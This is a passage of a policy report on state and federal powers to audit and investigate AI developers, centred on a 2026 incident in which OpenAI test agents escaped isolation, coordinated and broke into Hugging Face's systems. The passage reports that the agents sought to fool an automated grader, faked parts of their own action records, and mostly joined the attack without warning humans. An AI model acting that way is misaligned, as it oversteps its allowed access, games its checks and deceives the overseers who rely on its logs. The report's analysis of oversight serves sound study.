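California's AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency (enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. "State law" apparently means Californian law, so an audit conducted in San Francisco solely for the Illinois Act would probably not count, but one that also checked compliance with SB 53 would.

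To register, an auditor mainly has to disclose its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable. It doesn't have to pass a test. The law is stricter about the audit. The report must list any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor, which Illinois doesn't require. If the developer of the filter had handed over only 2,000 of the 2,400 requests and the auditor had noticed, the report would have to disclose the gap. The report goes to the developer, but the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it.

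The agency's investigative power is similarly limited, because AB 1405 lets it investigate auditors but not developers. When somebody reports an auditor for breaking the rules, the agency may investigate and obtain the information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke them. Auditors must keep the documents behind their findings for ten years, and those documents might include the developer's test results. Officials could therefore come across evidence that a safety claim was false, but only while investigating the auditor. They can remove a dishonest auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General, although complaints about licensed accountants go to the accountancy board.

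SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality for auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also have procedures for suspending or terminating a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

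Such an organisation can assess risk directly, not just legal compliance, so it could do more than the compulsory audit in Illinois to establish whether the 99% claim is true. Its experts might test the filter in Polish, for example, regardless of what the developer's framework promised. But the law gives the organisation no right of access, and a developer can decline to hire it. Its annual reports to the agency and the legislature cover its own methods, governance and funding, and need not include its findings about any developer.

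The main incentive to hire an auditor comes from the courts. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early draft would have gone much further, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), by presuming that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could rebut this. Legislators removed that presumption, as well as a later draft's plan for a state commission on AI standards and safety. Under the final version, a developer could show a jury its audit, and the injured person could reply, for example, that the auditor had tested the filter only in English.

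### New York: a new office without auditors

Accounts of New York's law disagree about whether it requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual audit by an independent third party, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also describes a duty to audit safety protocols. Both accounts fit the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and Cooley reports that it dropped the audit. The sections on transparency, reporting and penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain no audit duty.

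The amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, along with special protection for employees who report safety problems. In exchange, they created a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already oversees cybersecurity at banks and insurers.

That office receives most of its information without having to request it. Every three months, large developers must send it a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It can share incident reports and risk summaries with other authorities, including the Attorney General. The reporting sections do not authorise it to order a test, send in experts or enter premises.

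Two provisions might allow the office to ask for more. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office" and renew it at least every two years. The items listed after that phrase concern names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer would have a good case for refusing to attach its test files. The office's power to make rules is more promising because, according to Cooley, it extends to considering "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could propose requiring developers to report every request in a safeguard test, including those they excluded. Routine record review would then cover the 400 dropped requests. A rule restoring the annual audit would be easier to challenge, because the legislature had just removed it.

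New York's Attorney General can seek penalties on the same scale as in Illinois, and the state's Executive Law separately lets the office issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A false figure might meet that description if it appeared in the report on every new model, but might not if it appeared in only one report.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
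|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 (audits from 2028) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audit of large developers | Compulsory, every year | Voluntary | Not required |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Special protection for employees who report AI dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
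| Maximum for each later violation | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |

### Auditors whom the developer pays

States have few technical staff. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that just running an earlier version of the state's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditing the developers would presumably cost far more, and the state would have to compete with AI companies for the few hundred people who do this work. A private firm can pay market salaries and charge its client for them. It can also start sooner, because a developer can hire it while still training a model, whereas an agency may have to wait for a budget and procurement.

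Supporters of AB 1405 compared such audits to the audits of company accounts, and one argued at a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, and warned that a register without them would create distrust. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, because two accountants who examine the same books have settled rules to apply, while two AI auditors could choose different test requests and reach different block rates. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist. The agency's criteria under SB 813 are due a year before registration becomes compulsory, so the agency has some time to develop the missing standards.

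Even with settled standards, auditors would still depend on the developers that hire them. Illinois law requires developers to retain an auditor every year, so each report comes shortly before the developer decides whom to hire next. A developer that dislikes a finding can choose another auditor without giving a reason.

To keep auditors independent, Illinois forbids developers to make payment depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. California's SB 813 has the same rule on payment. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor could still favour the developer in the hope of another contract. It is also unclear whether the ban on a "financial interest" would stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

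AB 1405 deals with that problem better. Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they helped to design, and they may not assign to an audit anyone who worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer can therefore write a lenient report and apply once the audit is over. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

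None of the three states limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer, or requires developers to change auditors after a few years. Both measures would be hard to apply while there are so few auditors. Giving the Attorney General the unredacted report would be easier, and auditors would then know that someone other than the client might check whether they had played down a failure. Illinois could also let a public body approve the auditors that developers pay, as British financial regulators do with the experts who examine banks.

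## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation by consent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. No American AI law gave an outside auditor the right to find out why, but OpenAI invited investigators to do so. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, so readers can compare what the company and the outsiders found in the same records.

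OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is publicly available, but it ran with fewer safeguards in these tests.

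### Six days at OpenAI's offices

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR, the non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were assessing the models' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist started work that evening, expecting to stay for two days. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI then invited the three back twice to deal with gaps they had found in its data.

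They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a collection of transcripts showing what individual agents did. The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, which earlier evaluators had seldom seen in full. The collection of transcripts grew with each visit, and their conclusions changed as it grew.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant agent activity | State of the findings |
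|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not known at the time | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Agents' reasoning clearer; extent of coordination uncertain |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | Sequence of events reconstructed; faked records discovered |

To check whether OpenAI had given them enough records, the investigators picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. On the third, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the collection. That result is still compatible with about 4.7% of the messages coming from agents outside the collection. The messages and the agent records also both came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal a gap that affected both.

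Oversight bodies could use the same method on other claims. The developer with the 99% claim left out 400 of its 2,400 test requests, or one in six. If officials picked 17 requests at random from a complete log and looked for them in the developer's published test, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

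They needed that help because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If each contained just one million, a person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. The model made mistakes, including inventing differences between two datasets. It had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. A competitor's model would not have had that particular conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor.

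### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and their attempts at concealment. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the message boards that agents had improvised during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until 19 July. The investigators were not to assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company had responded.

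METR had just proposed a broader kind of investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. That is a reasonable defence of the limits OpenAI set, provided someone independent later examines the rest.

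OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, whereas under the Illinois law they would have to trust the developer, which describes its own redactions.

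OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit that they knew a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their admission supports Brundage and colleagues' warning that evaluators may soften criticism to keep their access, and suggests that refusing a fee does not remove that pressure.

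### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts agree in outline that agents stuck on extremely difficult or impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and pooled their work. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries would be, because the investigators relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on their findings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

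The outsiders estimate that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 used the message board and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. The last figure is approximate because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. In its summary, OpenAI mentions a "swarm" but does not give its size.

The accounts also differ on the apparent motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. The agents' reasoning indicates that they entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated grader, which they expected to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

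OpenAI's summary is closer to the investigators' view. OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents were still continuing the attack days after they had obtained the answer, because of their beliefs about the grader. The investigators' view therefore seems to explain the attack itself better. This also affects the choice of remedy, since hiding the solutions would not have stopped agents that already had them.

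A more serious discrepancy concerns the agents' records. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its actions. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but the investigators believed that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like the ones they examined. Because neither side answered the other before publication, readers cannot tell who is right. Until someone settles this, an oversight body should not assume that an agent's log is a reliable record of what it did.

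OpenAI's summary quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and declined to join. The investigators report that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. Someone who read only OpenAI's quotations could easily overestimate how often agents refused.

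The outside investigators also partly filled a gap in OpenAI's report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The investigators don't reproduce the instructions either, but they report that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail.

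OpenAI's report, however, is the better source on what its staff missed, which OpenAI had excluded from the outside investigation. In late May a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test and another improvised board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

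### What record review would have missed

| Finding or claim | Least intrusive step that could have established it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Record review, once OpenAI had announced it |
| Staff had seen warning signs since late May | Compelled disclosure of alerts and incident files |
| About 700 agents took part | Commissioned investigation |
| The agents mainly sought to fool the grader | Commissioned investigation |
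| Some agents faked parts of their own records | Commissioned investigation |
| OpenAI's normal safeguards greatly reduce such behaviour | Directed test |

After 26 August, an official could have learned about the missed warnings from OpenAI's report. Before then, the official would have needed the company's internal files but no special technical skill, because the decision to let the test continue on 27 June is easy to understand once found.

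The three findings in the middle of the table required more than access to the transcripts. A regulator could have compelled OpenAI to hand those over, but without experts and a great deal of computing power it could not have counted the participants or recognised a faked record. Even the experts needed a third visit, after their first search for deception missed the faking.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the last claim in the table. OpenAI says that in a new evaluation, which it designed after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. That is a reduction of more than 99%, similar to the hypothetical claim about the filter.

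An independent tester would need to know the starting rate and how OpenAI defined an attack. If the models attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave a rate of 0.1%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the tester would need 2,995 runs without an attack. Each run could involve hours of work by an agent, so the test would cost far more than sending 2,995 requests to a filter. The investigators had no mandate to run one.

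### Evaluators inside the company

The incident strengthened the argument for having outsiders in place before something goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it, since the first message board appeared during training in May. A pre-release test would also never have covered a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

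In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments.

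Under the terms reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication. It may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In August, OpenAI had the much broader right to remove anything non-public.

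METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier get less information but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The word "embedded" could therefore give the public too much confidence in some of the work.

Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet.

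OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, on 16 November for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements might still lead to fuller access later.

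The same few specialists are doing much of this work. METR had at most about 50 staff at the start of the year, so six people at Anthropic would be at least 12% of an organisation that size. METR also has to assess OpenAI and is investigating separate incidents in which Anthropic's agents entered outside systems. It depends on these companies for access, though it may not depend on them for fees.

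### A government tester and a voluntary accord

The UK AI Security Institute is a public body with a large technical staff, but it has no statutory power to demand access, so it too tests models by agreement. It can report what happens in its own tests without investigating the developer itself. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report in which the institute described unauthorised behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing. To trace such behaviour back to training, however, the institute would need internal records that a developer could refuse to provide. METR is in much the same position, although a developer may find it harder to refuse a government body.

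The US government has endorsed outside audits but has not gained a right to carry them out. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an external auditor and have a board committee review the results.

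Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for their internal controls are also due. Because the accord is voluntary, each auditor's access will depend mainly on its contract with the company.

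### The case for consent and the case against

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was fast. The outside investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and published their report four weeks later. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its questions about escaped agents on 6 November, ten weeks after that report.

Consent also produced more candid and detailed evidence than some legal powers could. The investigators questioned staff directly, which the EU's AI Office cannot require when it examines a general-purpose model. They read the raw reasoning of a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market and that the AI Office might have no power to evaluate. OpenAI's engineers helped them understand the data and repeated one of their checks on a larger sample, whereas a company that expected a fine might have sent its lawyers.

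But OpenAI decided when outsiders would come in. It announced an outside assessment only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. It had announced none after the alert of 27 June or the compromise of 5 July, when the public knew nothing about the problem. A legal trigger based on an incident's seriousness could have brought investigators in earlier, if the law also required the developer to report such incidents promptly.

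OpenAI also decided when the work would end. If it had not extended the original two days, the investigators would have had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and would probably not have found the faked records. They had some influence because they could publish the limitations of their data. OpenAI supplied the fuller set after they described those limitations in a draft. But that influence works only on a company that wants a credible report, and a developer with more to hide could decline to invite anyone.

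OpenAI excluded questions that are among the most important for regulators: how training produced the behaviour, whether the company responded adequately and whether its remedies will work. A legislature could keep the advantages of consent by letting a developer bring in approved investigators first. An oversight body would have the power to order the same access if the developer refused, limited the scope too tightly or ended the work early. The law would also need to require the developer to preserve its transcripts and the model from the day it discovers an incident. OpenAI kept the research model in encrypted storage, so an investigator with legal authority might still be able to test it.

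## United States federal powers: the FTC inquiry and the proposed investigation boards

OpenAI could limit what its invited investigators examined, but it cannot do the same to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. In October 2026 the FTC served binding demands for information on OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency's powers predate modern AI, and it can apply them to a safety claim only by treating the claim as a consumer matter. Members of Congress have proposed investigative powers designed for AI, but none of the bills discussed here appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

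### When a safety claim is a consumer matter

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

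A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it says that tests support the claim, it must have those tests. These rules help an agency with few AI specialists, because the FTC could challenge the 99% claim without establishing the filter's true block rate. Files showing that the developer had left out 400 requests might be enough.

In a similar case in 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general content. Workado accepted an order that forbids such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

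A claim about dangerous uses is harder to bring under this law. The developer could argue that its 99% figure appeared only in a technical report that no customer read, or that customers don't choose a chatbot for its resistance to hackers. The argument would be weak if the developer had repeated the figure in its advertising, and stronger if it had given the figure only to a regulator.

The ban on unfair practices applies even if a developer has made no promise. It covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC could try to apply it to a developer whose agents broke into other organisations' systems, but it would have to show how the break-ins injured consumers.

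### From a letter to a lawsuit

FTC staff can start with a letter asking for information. The company may refuse, though lying to a federal agency can be a crime. A letter takes little effort and may satisfy staff that there is nothing to pursue, but it doesn't help much if the company is hiding something.

Section 6(b) of the Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports, even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law. O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* that the agency sent such orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2024. The questions concerned investments and competition, not safety. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to reply and said the findings could inform its later actions. Its staff published their report a year after the orders. The agency could use the same power to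 ask every leading developer how it calculates a block rate and which requests it excludes, but if the report took another year, its findings might be out of date for the models it covered.

When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of administrative subpoena that can require documents, objects, written answers and testimony under oath. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation, and the recipient can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. Recipients need not be suspects, so the FTC could also question a developer's contractors, cloud company and former employees.

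If a company ignores a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce it. The company faces no automatic fine and is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. A developer can therefore delay compliance for months by taking its objections first to the commissioners and then to a judge.

None of these tools clearly lets the FTC order a developer to run a new test. Like European officials, FTC staff can test the public chatbot as ordinary subscribers, but only with black-box access. If the FTC sues in federal court, the rules of civil procedure allow it to inspect, test or sample relevant things in the developer's possession, within limits set by the judge. The FTC may therefore be able to direct a test only after it has gathered enough evidence to sue.

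Material the FTC collects by demand is exempt from public records requests. The exemption protects a list of wordings that get past a filter, but it also means the public may learn nothing unless the FTC brings a case.

### What the Facebook assessors missed

Most FTC cases of this kind end in a consent order, in which the company accepts duties without a trial. The order may require an independent assessor to examine the company for many years. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that the agency's investigations can end in civil penalties, but a first deceptive claim usually doesn't lead to them. The penalties mainly punish companies that later break an order.

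The best-known test of this arrangement is the FTC's 2012 order against Facebook, which followed charges that the company had deceived users about privacy. The order required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor, but the order required the FTC to approve the choice.

PwC examined the privacy controls that Facebook had described and tested whether they operated. It concluded that, from February 2015 to February 2017, the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. But Facebook had learned in December 2015, during that period, that the developer of a personality quiz on Facebook had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In 2014, the quiz had collected data on the friends of people who took it, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people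 were affected.

The quiz had gathered the data largely through features that Facebook offered to outside developers, so Facebook could pass a check of the listed controls while developers continued to collect data. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had not screened developers adequately and had enforced its own rules unevenly, depending partly on its financial interests. An assessor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by confirming that staff test the filter before every release without asking how many requests get through.

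Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking the 2012 order and accepted a stricter one. The new assessor had to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management's assertions. The FTC could remove the assessor as well as approve it. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, which suggests that the changes helped. The earlier failure shows that official approval of an auditor achieves little if the auditor's instructions are too narrow.

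### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. According to ABC News, it concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the demands cover documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and that other organisations will receive demands later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC wants marketing materials and plans to question senior executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, but these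 details come from an unnamed source.

The interest in marketing fits a deception case, in which officials compare what a company told customers with what its files show. CBS News says the FTC could make the companies testify "before Congress", but this is probably a mistake because the agency's own staff take testimony under such demands.

Keith (2026) noted on 1 October, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The agency does not appear to have announced a complaint or settlement by early December. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, relaying Bloomberg, notes that such investigations can end without formal action. The FTC already had some experience of questioning AI developers about harm, because it had earlier asked companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta how chatbots affect children.

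The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American industry leadership than with regulation. His membership gives critics a reason to ask whether the agency will pursue findings that embarrass leading American companies, though it isn't evidence that the inquiry is weak. State officials can act separately. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in the same week that the FTC made its demands.

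### What the Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits demands for documents much less than it limits entry to buildings. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand that salt producers file reports showing they were obeying an earlier order against unfair competition, despite the companies' objection that this was a fishing expedition.

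The Court required the inquiry to be within the agency's authority, the demand not to be too indefinite, and the information to be reasonably relevant. It said an agency may investigate on suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Congress could therefore let an AI regulator demand the files behind every published safety figure without first finding a reason to doubt it. A company could more easily resist a demand for every message ever sent there.

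Inspections face a stricter rule. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. He told the owner that no one had complained and that the business had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner.

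An inspector can get the warrant without evidence that the business broke the law, by showing that the agency chose it under a general plan with neutral criteria. A future AI inspectorate could plan to visit every developer within 30 days of a major release, and ask a judge for a warrant if a developer refused. Getting the warrant would take some time, though judges can issue such warrants without telling the company first.

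Courts exempt a few closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. A legislature would take a considerable risk by relying on AI becoming the fifth. Under the same decision, a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before being penalised for refusing.

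### A review board without subpoenas

The FTC looks for violations of the law, while other bodies investigate why something went wrong. The closest American precedent for such a body for AI is the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter government networks. The board, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), combined officials with experts from companies such as Google. It had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation.

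Its most revealing review, published in 2024, concerned Chinese hackers who had read officials' email through Microsoft's online service. Microsoft cooperated with the review. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key, and had left it uncorrected for months after realising it was wrong. Microsoft amended the explanation only after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

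The board exposed a misleading public statement by Microsoft without any legal power to compel cooperation. But Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells heavily to the government. A developer that depended less on federal contracts might have refused. The board also never produced a full review of the SolarWinds attack, even though the order that created it had made that attack its first subject.

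DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed to establish the board in statute and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not pass it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on what the board had achieved. The executive order that created the board did not protect its members from dismissal. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

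### Two proposed successors

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Two months later Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Both bills would create boards that investigate incidents but do not regulate companies.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
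|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent federal body | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Members | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Trigger | Major incidents, near misses and systemic weaknesses | Significant incidents that meet published criteria, after a majority vote |
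| Subpoenas | Yes, for evidence and witnesses | None mentioned in published summaries |
| Confidentiality | Anonymised, voluntary reports of near misses | Rules to protect sensitive material |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | Recommendations; published summaries do not mention a duty to publish reports |

The clearest difference is the subpoena, which ExecutiveGov reports Markey's board could use to obtain evidence about technical, organisational and systemic causes. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that critics object that companies currently largely investigate their own agents' break-ins. With a subpoena, the board could have asked OpenAI about the periods and questions it kept out of the July investigation.

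Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ROOT CAUSE Act would set rules on access to information, which might include some compulsory powers. Without them, the new board would have the same weakness as the old one. The new board's place inside CISA could also make it reluctant to criticise the agency, whereas Markey's bill expressly directs its board to examine failures of government oversight.

It is unclear whether Markey's board would review the attack on Hugging Face. SC Media describes the board as reviewing attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may be neither. The attack would probably qualify under ExecutiveGov's broader description, which includes other non-federal systems, "particularly" those supporting critical infrastructure. Neither board would investigate the 99% claim merely because it was false; there would first have to be a breach,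 a near miss or a wider weakness.

Five presidential appointees cannot analyse more than a thousand agents' transcripts, so either board would depend on technical staff. Markey's bill would need to fund specialists or contractors, who would also need secure computers to run models. The BRIDGE AI Act, a companion to the ROOT CAUSE Act, would start a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists to CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists national laboratories, universities and private companies as possible sources of recruits. Some of those recruits could presumably help the board.

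### Why investigators of causes seldom punish

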